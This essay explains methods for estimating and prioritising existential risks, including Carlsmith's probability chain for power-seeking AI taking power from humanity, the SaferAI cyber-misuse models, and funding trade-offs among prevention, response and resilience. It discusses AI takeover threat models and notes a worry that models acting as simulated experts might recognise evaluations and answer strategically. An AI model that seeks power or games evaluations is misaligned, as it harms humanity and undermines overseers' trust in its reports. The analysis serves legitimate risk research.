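Nobody has a record of AI systems taking power from humanity, so estimates of that risk rely heavily on judgement. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made public in 2021. He divided the path into six premises and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

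| Premise | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2070, people can afford to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
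| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported a total of about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. Both figures predate ChatGPT, and anyone repeating the exercise today would have much more evidence about the first two premises.

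The total is very sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Raising each of the first five by 15%, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%, doubles it. Few people could say with confidence whether the probability of a step like Carlsmith's fourth is 65% or 80%, but using 80% instead of 65% for all six steps raises the total from 7.5% to 26%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this way of estimating tends to give answers that are too low. He calls it the multiple-stage fallacy: someone lists many stages that an event must pass through, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a small number. Yudkowsky thinks people who do this forget to estimate each stage's probability as if the earlier stages had already happened, avoid probabilities close to 1, and overlook other ways the event could happen. One of his examples is from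 August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. An even chance at each stage gives about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the stages were clearly related, since a candidate who had survived the first three had shown support that would help with the others.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the same objection to Carlsmith's estimate. He also argued in 2022 that AI catastrophe is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures could be enough to cause it. On this view, the good outcome has many requirements. For instance, researchers must find a way to make advanced AI safe, and developers must use it. If there were six such requirements, each with a 0.8 chance of being met, the chance of a good outcome would be 26% and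 the chance of catastrophe 74%. If catastrophe instead required six steps with the same probabilities, its chance would be 26%.

Multiplying the probabilities is not itself a fallacy. Carlsmith's probabilities are explicitly conditional, so he didn't ignore the first problem, and he gave his last premise 95%, so he didn't always avoid high numbers. His conditional estimates may still be too low. Soares's framing is open to the same objection he makes, because a pessimist can lower the estimated chance of survival by thinking of more things that have to go right. Both arguments depend on which items on their lists are really necessary. If society could recover from failing to meet one of Soares's six requirements, that requirement doesn't belong in the product.

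A single intuitive estimate for the whole path has problems too, because it gives critics no specific step to dispute. A reasonable check is to estimate the same outcome twice, once with six steps and once with two or three. If the answers differ by a factor of ten, at least one set of numbers is wrong, although the comparison alone won't show which.

### Dependent steps and missing routes

Yudkowsky's objection combines two errors that need different corrections. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is, each of six steps towards catastrophe has an 80% chance. If it is easy to control, each has a 20% chance. An expert asked about any step separately would correctly answer 50%, and multiplying the six answers gives 1.6%. The correct total is

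0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶ = 0.13

or 13%, more than eight times as much. Once the first step has happened, AI is more likely to be the hard kind, so the second step should get 68%, and the last few should get nearly 80%. The diagram needs no new path. Only the numbers on its arrows have to change.

More accurate probabilities on those arrows can't correct for a missing route. If catastrophe could also happen without any of the six steps, with an independent chance of 10%, the total would be 22%, but someone who had estimated the first path perfectly would still say 13%. The analyst has to draw the other route or add a "leak" term, the probability that the outcome happens through some cause the diagram doesn't show. This term, whose size is also a guess, is the numerical version of Barrett and Baum's "other" boxes.

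Missing routes always make the estimate too low. Ignoring dependence can make it too low or too high, as the earlier examples of AND and OR gates showed. Underestimating is the more dangerous error, and the GCRI models illustrate it. The 2013 model assumes that false alarms arrive at a constant rate. Baum and colleagues later pointed out that military exercises, which can look like preparations for an attack, often become more frequent when tensions are high, which is also when leaders are more likely to believe an alarm.

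### Estimating the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks

In December 2025 a group based mainly at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published three papers that combine records, models and judgement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* explains why they thought this necessary. Developers usually test what an AI system can do, but a test score is only one input to an estimate of risk, because it leaves out who would misuse the system, whom they would attack and how.

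Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, begin by choosing scenarios. For cyberattacks they combined types of attacker, target and method, which gave 560 possibilities, and narrowed these down to a few that were realistic and that AI might affect. The group modelled nine in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each scenario uses the same formula:

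expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

For an attack to succeed, the attacker must complete every necessary step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. Each step's probability is conditional on the previous step succeeding. The group first estimated a baseline in which AI gives attackers no useful help, using incident reports, crime statistics and reviews by security experts. To test one reviewer, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This suggests he was reading carefully, though it doesn't show that the other nine were right.

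As a measurable sign of how much an AI system would help attackers, they then chose two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each factor in the formula, they picked about five tasks of increasing difficulty and asked, for each one, what the factor would be if attackers had an AI that could reliably do that task but nothing harder. The answers connect test scores to probabilities, but they are judgements because nobody has measured the connection.

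The group invited 43 security experts to make these judgements, and nine agreed. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They discussed their answers and then revised them. A single scenario, ransomware against small businesses, required 50 such estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the group had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary security experts.

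A Bayesian network combines the estimates. Each run takes all its values from one expert, so an expert's pessimism carries through every step. This preserves one kind of dependence but leaves out others. For example, the number of attackers doesn't rise when attacks become more likely to succeed, although success would probably attract more of them. Murray and colleagues also set the leak term to zero for simplicity, and acknowledge that they have not included every path.

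In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than in the baseline, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. Expected losses were lower for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The group thinks this is partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the very large losses and lowered the average. In the one scenario that both kinds of expert assessed, the simulated experts' probability estimates were on average within 6% of the humans'. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. Since the other eight scenarios depend on simulated experts alone, the direction of the results is more believable than their size. The group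 advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

These estimates stop well short of existential catastrophe. They measure annual losses in dollars, which puts them in the harmful-event box of Aird and colleagues' diagram, mostly at its milder end. Extending them to existential catastrophe would require estimating whether sabotage of a power grid could spread into a global catastrophe and whether civilisation would recover. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that cascade over time. They also say it probably underestimates the total when much of the risk comes from rare, extreme losses, which would include existential catastrophe.

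Researchers hope to extend the method to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI. Records will help less with these risks. The lack of recent biological attacks gives only an upper limit on how common they are, and loss of control has no baseline without AI.

### Estimates that nobody can check

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, describes the obstacles that such models still face. Murray co-wrote it, so some of the criticism comes from people who developed the method. The report finds weaknesses in all three kinds of evidence it considers. Benchmarks and other experiments can show that an AI system has an ability, but not how often people will use it to do harm. Incident databases rarely record what AI contributed to an attack. Experts who understand both AI and the relevant danger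 are scarce, and they need data from the other two sources to make sensible estimates. It is also getting harder to find out how attackers would do without AI, which is the baseline for comparison, because they are adopting it in ways that outsiders can't see.

Dependence between parameters becomes harder to handle as models grow. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated, so five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Most current models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But estimating every correlation could add more uncertainty than it removes. This is a practical reason to use models with fewer steps, and it supports Yudkowsky's suspicion of long chains, though his reason is different.

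Any set of scenarios covers only part of the risk, so workshop participants thought that many current methods give something closer to a lower bound. A lower bound may be enough to compare two defences, but it can't show that an AI system is safe, because the missing scenarios might account for most of the risk.

The hardest problem is validation. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the results stay stable when uncertain inputs change, and whether models with different structures agree. These checks can expose a fragile estimate, but they would not detect a path to catastrophe that every modeller had overlooked.

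Simulated experts raise a further difficulty because they assess the risks of systems like themselves. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models might recognise when they are being evaluated and give biased answers, perhaps strategically. They would still keep simulated experts as a supplement, with human oversight, because there are too few human experts to produce thousands of estimates.

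### Turning written arguments into networks

Language models can also help build the diagram itself. Meyer's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), presents AMTAIR, a system that converts written arguments about AI risk into Bayesian networks. A language model first extracts the claims and arranges them in a hierarchy that shows which claims bear on which others. The system then adds probabilities so that a computer can calculate with the network. Meyer wants to use such networks to compare different writers' views, test the effects of policies and update estimates from prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

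In Meyer's main test case, AMTAIR extracted a complex model from Carlsmith's argument in minutes, whereas building one by hand takes weeks. Meyer describes the extraction as imperfect and the validation as preliminary, so the test shows that the approach is feasible but not how often it misrepresents an author's argument. That error rate would be worth measuring, for example by having several people build networks from the same essay and comparing theirs with AMTAIR's.

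Even a perfect extraction would reproduce only what the author wrote. An extraction from Carlsmith's original report would give about 5% and carry over any errors in his conditional probabilities. If Soares is right that there are other routes to catastrophe, the resulting network would omit them.

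## Dividing effort among the steps

A funder who accepts every probability on a diagram still has to decide which step to fund. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability that a risk gets past prevention, response and resilience as p = c × g × e, with one factor for each defence. They propose comparing how many times the available money could halve each factor.

Suppose a risk has c = 0.2, g = 0.1 and e = 0.05, so that their product, p, is 0.001. Halving any one factor halves p to 0.0005. Subtracting 0.02 from one factor lowers p to 0.0009 if the factor is c, 0.0008 if it is g, and 0.0006 if it is e. Subtracting x from c lowers p by x × g × e, which is a fraction x/c of p. The same reasoning applies to g and e, so p falls by a tenth when 0.02 is subtracted from c and by two-fifths when it is subtracted from e.

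Those last three figures would make resilience the best investment if an improvement of two percentage points took the same effort at every barrier, but there is no particular reason why it should. Any proportional cut in a factor cuts p by the same proportion, so a 10% cut in any factor cuts p by 10%. Halvings are convenient because only their number matters: after k of them, in any combination, the risk is p/2ᵏ.

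Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that a factor close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a small one, because halving it means stopping about half of all cases at a barrier that currently stops almost none. This is plausible when physical limits make the barrier nearly impossible to strengthen. But a factor can also be close to 100% because nobody has tried to reduce it, and then the first measures might be cheap.

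### When to spread the money

The halving rule alone doesn't favour spreading money over all three barriers. The case for that depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each further halving at the same barrier costs more than the last. Here are some invented prices:

| | First halving | Second halving | Third halving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention (c) | $10 million | $20 million | $40 million |
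| Response (g) | $15 million | $30 million | $60 million |
| Resilience (e) | $25 million | $50 million | $100 million |

A funder with $10 million should spend it all on prevention. With $25 million, the best option is to halve c and g once each. With $70 million, a funder can halve c twice and g and e once each, which reduces the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 16,000. Spending the same $70 million entirely on prevention would halve the risk only three times, to 1 in 8,000.

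Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that defending in depth tends to be optimal if and only if the total budget is fairly large. That total includes everyone's spending. If governments had already paid for two halvings of prevention and one of response, a foundation with $25 million should put all of it into resilience, because the next halving would be cheapest there. A small donor therefore has no reason to balance its own spending just because the world's budget should be balanced. A balanced world budget also doesn't have to be split equally. In the $70 million budget, prevention gets $30 million, response $15 million and resilience $25 million.

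Their example of a barrier that should get no effort is the response to a large asteroid, where g is close to 1 and they doubt that much can reduce it. But elsewhere in the paper they count some advance preparations as part of the response barrier, because these would limit the damage once it had begun, and they call such preparations particularly important for risks that are global from the start. So the advice is better understood as a warning against relying on a reaction after the impact.

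### What a shortcut does to the rule

The halving rule assumes that the risk has to pass every barrier. Suppose the first catastrophe in the example can also lead straight to extinction, with a probability of 0.002, and that this never happens in the same case as the staged route. The total is then

0.2 × (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.002) = 0.0014

Halving c still cuts the total by 50%, to 0.0007. Halving e now cuts it by only 36%, to 0.0009, because better resilience doesn't reduce the risk from the direct route. Halving g has the same effect as halving e. Resilience would be better value only if halving e costs less than about 71% of what halving c costs.

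Further work on resilience also reduces risk by a smaller proportion each time. A second halving of e reduces the remaining risk by 28% and a third by 19%, and even perfect resilience would leave a risk of 0.0004. With a shortcut in the diagram, returns diminish even if every halving takes the same effort.

Adding a shortcut therefore makes it more valuable to work on steps that every path shares. The shared step comes first in this example, but it could also come late. Suppose a second hazard, such as a volcanic winter, leads to the same kind of global catastrophe with a probability of 0.01, and e is 0.05 for it too. If the two hazards never coincide, this adds 0.0005 and brings the total to 0.0019. Halving e now removes 0.00075, while halving c removes 0.0007 as before. Resilience now reduces the total more than prevention does, although nothing about the first hazard has changed. A specialist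 in the first hazard could therefore be correct to recommend prevention, and a funder responsible for both hazards could be correct to recommend resilience.

### Bottlenecks and importance measures

Bottleneck analysis identifies steps that every path must pass through. The analyst deletes each node in turn and checks whether any path still leads from a first event to existential catastrophe. With one hazard and the shortcut, the first catastrophe is a bottleneck because deleting it leaves no path, but "global catastrophe" is not, because the direct route remains. If no step is a bottleneck, the analyst looks for the smallest set of steps that together block every path, or the set that takes the fewest resources to block.

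Engineers do the same with a fault tree by listing its path sets. A path set is a group of failures such that preventing all of them rules out the top event. For the laboratory described earlier, one path set is the infection and the steriliser breakdown, and the other is the quarantine failure and the steriliser breakdown. The breakdown is in both, so no plan can guarantee safety without preventing it.

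This search needs no probabilities, which makes it quick but crude. If the direct route had a probability of one in a billion, "global catastrophe" would still fail the test, even though nearly all the risk passed through it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* argues more generally that scenarios without estimates cannot support real decisions about trade-offs.

Importance measures bring the probabilities back in. Three are standard for fault trees:

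- Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the total risk that comes from combinations of failures including a given event.
- Birnbaum importance is how much the total risk changes per unit of change in the event's probability.
- Risk achievement worth is how many times larger the total risk would be if the event were certain.

Here is Fussell–Vesely importance for the example with one hazard and a shortcut, together with the effect of halving each probability:

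| Event | Share of the total risk | Cut in total risk from halving it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First catastrophe | 100% | 50% |
| Catastrophe becomes global | 71% | 36% |
| Global catastrophe leads to extinction | 71% | 36% |
| Direct route to extinction | 29% | 14% |

The last column is half of the one before it, so this measure extends the halving rule to diagrams with more than one path. Birnbaum importance extends the comparison of equal 0.02 cuts, and it ranks the same events in the opposite order. It puts the direct route first, because a percentage point off that route's probability reduces the overall risk 10 times as much as a point off e and nearly 30 times as much as a point off c. An analyst should use the first ranking if the effort needed for an improvement depends on the proportion by which it cuts a probability, and the second if the effort depends on the number of percentage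 points. For most steps towards extinction, nobody has good evidence about which applies.

Risk achievement worth is more useful for deciding what to protect. The total risk would be almost 15 times as large if resilience disappeared and e rose to 1, but only 5 times as large if the first catastrophe were certain to happen. Existing food stores and isolated communities may therefore deserve protection even if adding to them would be a poor investment.

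### Risk reduction per dollar

None of these measures includes a price. The quantity to compare is

risk reduction per dollar = total risk × share of it passing through the step × proportional cut in the step ÷ cost

If halving c costs $50 million, each million dollars reduces the risk by 14 in a million. If halving e costs $20 million, each million dollars reduces the risk by 25 in a million, so resilience is the better investment despite its smaller share.

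Funders often have no such prices, so they use neglectedness, meaning how little effort a problem already receives, as a clue. The reasoning is clearest if returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of the total spent achieves the same amount. The value of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to the money already spent. If one field has received $1 million and another $1 billion, and they are otherwise alike, another dollar does a thousand times as much good in the first. But the fields may well differ in other ways, since a field can be neglected because competent people looked at it and found nothing useful to do. An analyst who has estimated what the next dollar would achieve shouldn't count neglectedness again, because the estimate already includes it.

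### A worked comparison of food resilience and AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) estimates the value of a dollar spent on each of two steps. The first is preparing foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. These could keep people alive after a nuclear war between Russia and the United States, whose smoke might block the sun for five to ten years, or after smaller disasters that cut world harvests by about a tenth. The second is research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do every human task at least as well as people.

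The food side has two versions. Anders Sandberg, who also co-wrote the three-barrier paper, chose the inputs for one. The other relies partly on a survey by ALLFED, an organisation that works on resilient foods. Their average values are:

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of planning and research | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
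| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss of humanity's long-term potential from such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the programme would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a 10% harvest shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
| Loss of long-term potential from a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |

The survey version bases its probability of war on the 2013 fault tree of false alarms by Barrett and colleagues, but lowers the estimate to account for 47 years without an inadvertent war. It therefore leaves out deliberate first strikes and wars involving China.

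A rough calculation with Sandberg's averages, counting only nuclear war, gives 0.005 × 75 × 0.07 × 0.2, or about 0.005, so $40 million would preserve around half a percent of humanity's long-term potential. The actual model draws each input from a range and repeats this up to 32,000 times.

The AI side assumes that about 500 people will be working on safety by the time dangerous systems exist, and that doubling the total work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. A new researcher costs $6 million over a career and, by attracting others, adds 2.3 people to the eventual field. The comparison is with money spent on AI safety after the first $3 billion.

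| Money for resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The next dollar | 400 times as cost-effective as AI safety (98% confidence that it is better) | 100 times (99%) |
| Average over the whole programme | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

The large differences between the rows come from assuming logarithmic returns when direct spending on preparing resilient foods had been less than $1 million. The survey version gives higher multiples but less confidence, because its inputs vary more and a small chance of enormous benefits raises its average. AI safety became the better use of the next dollar only when three inputs were moved to their pessimistic ends in the survey version, and five in Sandberg's.

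That test covers only the uncertainty inside the model, and some of the inputs are weak. Only 8 of the 32 researchers invited to the survey replied, and two of them were also authors of the paper. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that the answers from people affiliated with ALLFED could favour its work. The two versions differ by a factor of more than 400 on how much a 10% shortfall would damage the long-term future. They still reach similar conclusions, partly because nuclear war alone is enough to support the conclusion in Sandberg's version.

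They also ran an "importance analysis", their software's term for ranking inputs by how closely each one's variation tracks the variation in the result. This is different from the fault-tree measures, though the two are easy to confuse. In Sandberg's version, the probability of nuclear war ranked first. This suggests that better estimates of that probability would reduce the uncertainty in the result most, but it doesn't show whether preventing war is the best use of money.

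The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, commissioned three reviews of the paper. The cost-effectiveness analyst Alex Bates called the topic extremely important but thought it premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods based on this paper alone. His main complaint is that the paper compares resilient foods with AI safety but not with doing nothing. A mediocre case for resilient foods could then look excellent beside a poor case for AI safety, and the comparison might not show that both were harmful. Doing nothing might also work fairly well, since companies have commercial reasons to develop such foods.

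In their reply, Denkenberger and colleagues pointed out that the paper also gives an absolute benefit per dollar. They compared it with a published benchmark for the last dollar given by Open Philanthropy, a large funder, and found resilient foods about 10,000 times as cost-effective. A multiple that large might mean that funders had missed an extraordinary opportunity, or that an input was badly wrong.

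Bates found it absurd on its face that $86 million of research could prevent about 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, since the model appears to depend on supply chains surviving and factories switching over smoothly. Denkenberger and colleagues conceded that their cost estimate was probably too low. Bates also questioned the logarithmic returns, because if the money buys an invention that either works or doesn't, the early dollars achieve nothing by themselves and the estimated value of the next dollar is meaningless. Denkenberger and colleagues answered that the money would pay for separate pieces of planning, research and pilot projects, some of them cheap. This is a reasonable defence of diminishing returns, though it doesn't support a particular curve. Bates also argued that the paper should have explored discounting future costs and benefits, which they accepted as a subject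 for later work.

Anca Hanea, a specialist in expert judgement, noted that nobody had tested whether a differently structured model would produce the same result. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, had compared AI safety with planning for a worldwide loss of industry. Their result was much less decisive, with a 50% to 88% probability that the planning was better value.

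The 2022 paper makes a good case that someone should fund the first few million dollars of work on resilient foods. Its case for ranking resilient foods above AI safety is much weaker, and anyone repeating the comparison now should replace the AI inputs. The paper also supports its case by citing the three-barrier model as implying that funders should usually spend equally on all three barriers, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't say this. According to the paper, most money for nuclear security goes to prevention, including about $2 billion of American spending on non-proliferation in 2021. That imbalance suggests that the chance of resilience failing may still be cheap to halve, but we would need cost estimates to know.

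### Should prevention get more?

In *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, Vasco Grilo suggests that it may be better to spend more on prevention than on response, and more on response than on resilience. The earlier barriers deal with milder events, which are far more likely.

His model uses r, the population at the start of a year divided by the population at the end, so r = 1,000 means that one person in a thousand is left. Grilo assumes that saving a life is worth r times as much as in a year when the population stays the same, and that the cost of saving one doesn't change. He also assumes that r follows a power law, with a probability density proportional to r^−(α+1). The expected value of saving a life at a given severity is then proportional to

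r × r^−(α+1) = r^−α

which falls as r rises. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 9% chance that a catastrophe would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction. From these figures he derives α = 0.153, which makes a life saved at r = 1,000 worth 35% as much in expectation as one saved in normal times.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the argument depended heavily on the power law. The largest events sometimes have a different mechanism from the smaller ones and happen more often than a curve fitted to the smaller ones would predict. A powerful new technology could be such a mechanism, and there are no data on catastrophes of that size. Grilo answered that the largest wars are rarer than a power law predicts, which is relevant to wars but is little evidence about new technology.

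Another commenter raised a problem that seems more serious. The formula gives the value at one exact severity, but real programmes work over a range. A food store that helps when 99.9% of people have died will also help when 99.95% have. Over a tenfold range of r, such as 1 to 10 or 1,000 to 10,000, the expected value is proportional to r^(1−α), which rises with severity whenever α is below 1. With Grilo's α of 0.153, saving a life is worth about 350 times as much in the range from 1,000 to 10,000 as in the range from 1 to 10, which is the opposite of what he concluded. His conclusion would hold if α were above 1, and he cites figures of around 1.6 for war deaths. For catastrophes in general, though, an α of 1 would put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 1 in 20 million, and Grilo's own estimate is 1 in 1,000. He accepted that it may be better to think of work against war deaths in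 terms of ranges.

There is a simpler argument for favouring prevention, and Cotton-Barratt agrees with it. He said that the three-barrier paper considered only extinction, and that society should lean towards response and especially prevention because they also protect other things people value. Give the first catastrophe a harm of 1, its becoming global a further 100, and extinction a further 10,000. With the original c, g and e, the expected harm is

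0.2 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 12.2

Halving c reduces the expected harm by 6.1, halving g by 6 and halving e by 5. If extinction counts for only 1,000, the reductions are 1.6, 1.5 and 0.5. At equal cost, prevention (lowering c) always reduces harm the most, because every kind of harm depends on a catastrophe starting, but its advantage is small for anyone who thinks extinction is overwhelmingly worse than the other harms.

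### When one barrier affects another

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list their omission of interactions between barriers as a limitation. Interactions can help as well as harm. A programme that reduces both c and g by 30% leaves 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the risk, slightly less than the 50% left by halving c, though it might look unimpressive to a specialist in either barrier.

Better resilience could weaken prevention, because leaders might keep larger arsenals if they knew that people could eat after a nuclear war. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated the size of this effect from the Cold War, when predictions of nuclear winter raised expected deaths roughly tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions. Arsenals shrank by about 20%, which reduced the potential damage by perhaps 10%. The response was therefore about a hundredth of the change in expected harm, which suggested that the programme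 would lose around 1% of its benefit. The survey version of the model uses 4% to be cautious, and Sandberg's uses 0.4%.

This is one historical case with several other explanations, including the Soviet Union's lack of money. But only a large error in the estimate would matter. If resilience work halves e, it does net harm only if it also more than doubles the chance of war. An analyst who suspects an interaction should recalculate the whole product, updating every factor that changes, and then apply the halving rule to the result.

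### Combining several risks

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also don't say how to divide money between different risks. They suggest that someone could write pᵢ = cᵢ × gᵢ × eᵢ for each risk and make assumptions about how spending changes each factor. Adding the results would be slightly wrong, because humanity can go extinct only once. Toby Ord discusses this arithmetic in *The Precipice*.

If the risks are independent, the total follows the formula for an OR gate, so risks of 20% and 10% make a total of 28%. Eliminating the larger risk lowers the total by 18 percentage points and eliminating the smaller lowers it by 8, so the larger risk is 2.25 times as valuable to eliminate although it is only twice as big. This disproportion is extreme when one risk dominates. With risks of 90% and 10%, eliminating the larger lowers the total by 81 points and eliminating the smaller lowers it by 1, because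 a world saved from the smaller risk would probably still succumb to the larger one.

The benefit of eliminating a risk also depends on how much the risks overlap. If the 10% risk occurs only in cases where the 20% risk would have ended humanity anyway, the total risk is 20% and eliminating the smaller risk does not reduce it. If the two never occur in the same case, the total is 30% and eliminating either one reduces it by that risk's full size.

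Reducing one independent risk makes it more valuable to reduce another. Once the 20% risk has gone, eliminating the 10% risk lowers the total by 10 percentage points instead of 8. For barriers on a single path, progress on one makes progress on the others less valuable. In the original example, halving e lowers the risk by 0.0005, but by only 0.00025 if someone has already halved c. A funder who expects others to succeed at prevention therefore has less reason to pay for resilience against the same risk, and slightly more reason to work on a different one.

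At the levels of risk that Ord estimates, the correction for overlap between risks is modest. If all other risks together carry a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century, eliminating a small independent risk lowers the total by five-sixths of that risk's probability. The one-sixth difference is much smaller than the errors in the probability estimates, so adding small risks together is usually accurate enough for choosing between programmes.

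## Choosing which questions to research

Large errors in probability estimates are one reason to pay for research before choosing a programme. Research can also lower existential risk directly. A new vaccine platform that scientists can quickly adapt to new viruses makes an outbreak less likely to become a pandemic. But a historian's findings about how societies recovered from past collapses reduce risk only if somebody acts differently because of them, for example by paying for seed banks instead of refuges.

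On a diagram, the vaccine platform is an intervention with an arrow to the step it makes less likely, so a funder can compare it with other interventions by risk reduction per dollar. The historian's study has value only through the funder's decision, so an influence diagram has an information arc from the study's answer to that decision and no arrow from the study to any step. A funder can use diagrams without decision nodes, such as those of Aird and colleagues, to find questions to study, but not to work out how much the answers are worth.

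Some projects both inform a decision and make a step on the path to catastrophe less dangerous. A pilot plant that turned natural gas into edible protein would show how much the protein costs to make and add a little production capacity. Other projects inform a decision but make a step more dangerous. An experiment to find out whether a virus could become more contagious might help health authorities learn what to watch for, but it would also create hazardous information. A funder should subtract that added risk from the value of the answer.

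### When an answer is worth paying for

The value of information is how much better someone can expect a decision to be if they learn the answer to a question before making it. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects, and the better choice depends on a question with a 20% chance of the answer "yes":

| | Project A removes | Project B removes | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
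| Answer is yes (20%) | 3 points of risk | 1 point | A |
| Answer is no (80%) | 0 points | 1 point | B |
| Answer unknown | 0.6 points on average | 1 point | B |

Without the answer, the funder should choose B and remove 1.0 point. With the answer, the funder can switch to A whenever it is yes, and should expect to remove

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 points

The answer is therefore worth 0.4 points. It would be worth more if the funder had been less sure what to do. If the chance of a yes were 1 in 3, the two projects would look equally good beforehand, and the answer would be worth 0.67 points.

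Suppose instead that A removes only 0.9 points if the answer is yes. B is then better in both cases, so the answer has no decision value, however surprising it is. It would also have none if the funder could afford both projects or had already signed a contract for B.

Real studies can be wrong. In the original example, a study that gave the right answer 90% of the time would be worth 0.28 points, but one that was right only two times in three would be worth nothing. A "yes" from the less reliable study would raise the chance that the answer is yes from 20% to 33%. At 33%, A is only as good as B, so the funder gains nothing by switching.

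The funder can decide how much to pay for an answer without putting a price on human survival. If the study is paid for from the project's budget, and the project's benefit falls in proportion to its budget, a perfect answer is worth up to about 29% of that budget. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, takes a similar approach to research on global catastrophic risk (GCR), using two types of near-Earth object that could strike the planet as an example. Barrett values information by how much more cost-effectively people could reduce risk with it, to avoid equating lives with dollars, which may be inappropriate for catastrophes on this scale. The paper concludes that even imperfect information could have significant value.

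The input that contributes most to the uncertainty in a result may not be the best one to study. In Sandberg's comparison of resilient foods with AI safety, the probability of nuclear war contributed most to the uncertainty, but the ranking reversed only when five inputs were set to pessimistic values at once. Learning the true probability of war might have greatly changed the estimated benefit without changing the choice between the two programmes.

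### Research agendas and the hypotheses they depend on

Some research is worth doing only if a disputed claim is true. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah (2019), maps how such claims connect to each other and to possible problems and solutions. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Someone who doubts that advanced AI will pursue goals of its own, for instance, has less reason to fund theoretical work on controlling a system that does.

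Cottier and Shah wanted to help researchers identify their disagreements and discuss them more productively. They warned that the map left out many reasons for and against each idea, as well as premises that people in AI safety already shared, such as that AI will operate in places where its failure could be catastrophic. A commenter noted that the map covered technical accidents but not deliberate misuse or AI's effect on other dangers such as nuclear war. A funder who used it to divide an AI budget would overlook those problems.

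The MTAIR project, which built on the map, tried to model what each research agenda needs to succeed. In its model, people can avoid building a dangerously misaligned AI in three ways: they never build AI advanced enough to be dangerous, they correct its faults as they go along, or they work out how to align it beforehand. Most of the agendas in the model aim at the third, so they matter much less if correcting faults along the way would be enough.

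The most detailed example is iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for training AI in repeated rounds. A person works with AI assistants on problems too hard for the person alone, developers train a new system to do what the whole team did, and the new system provides the assistants for the next round. The model counts this research as successful only if three conditions all hold:

- The research finishes before somebody builds an unaligned advanced AI.
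- The resulting systems can compete with other AI on training cost, running cost and ability.
- A system that perfectly met its training objective would be trying to do what its overseers want.

Researchers could study whether a condition holds before anyone funds the full programme. Suppose the programme costs $10 million, and a $1 million study could establish whether the method can be competitive. If there is an even chance that it can't, the study saves $5 million on average, provided the funder would stop after a bad result. If the funder would continue anyway, the study wastes $1 million.

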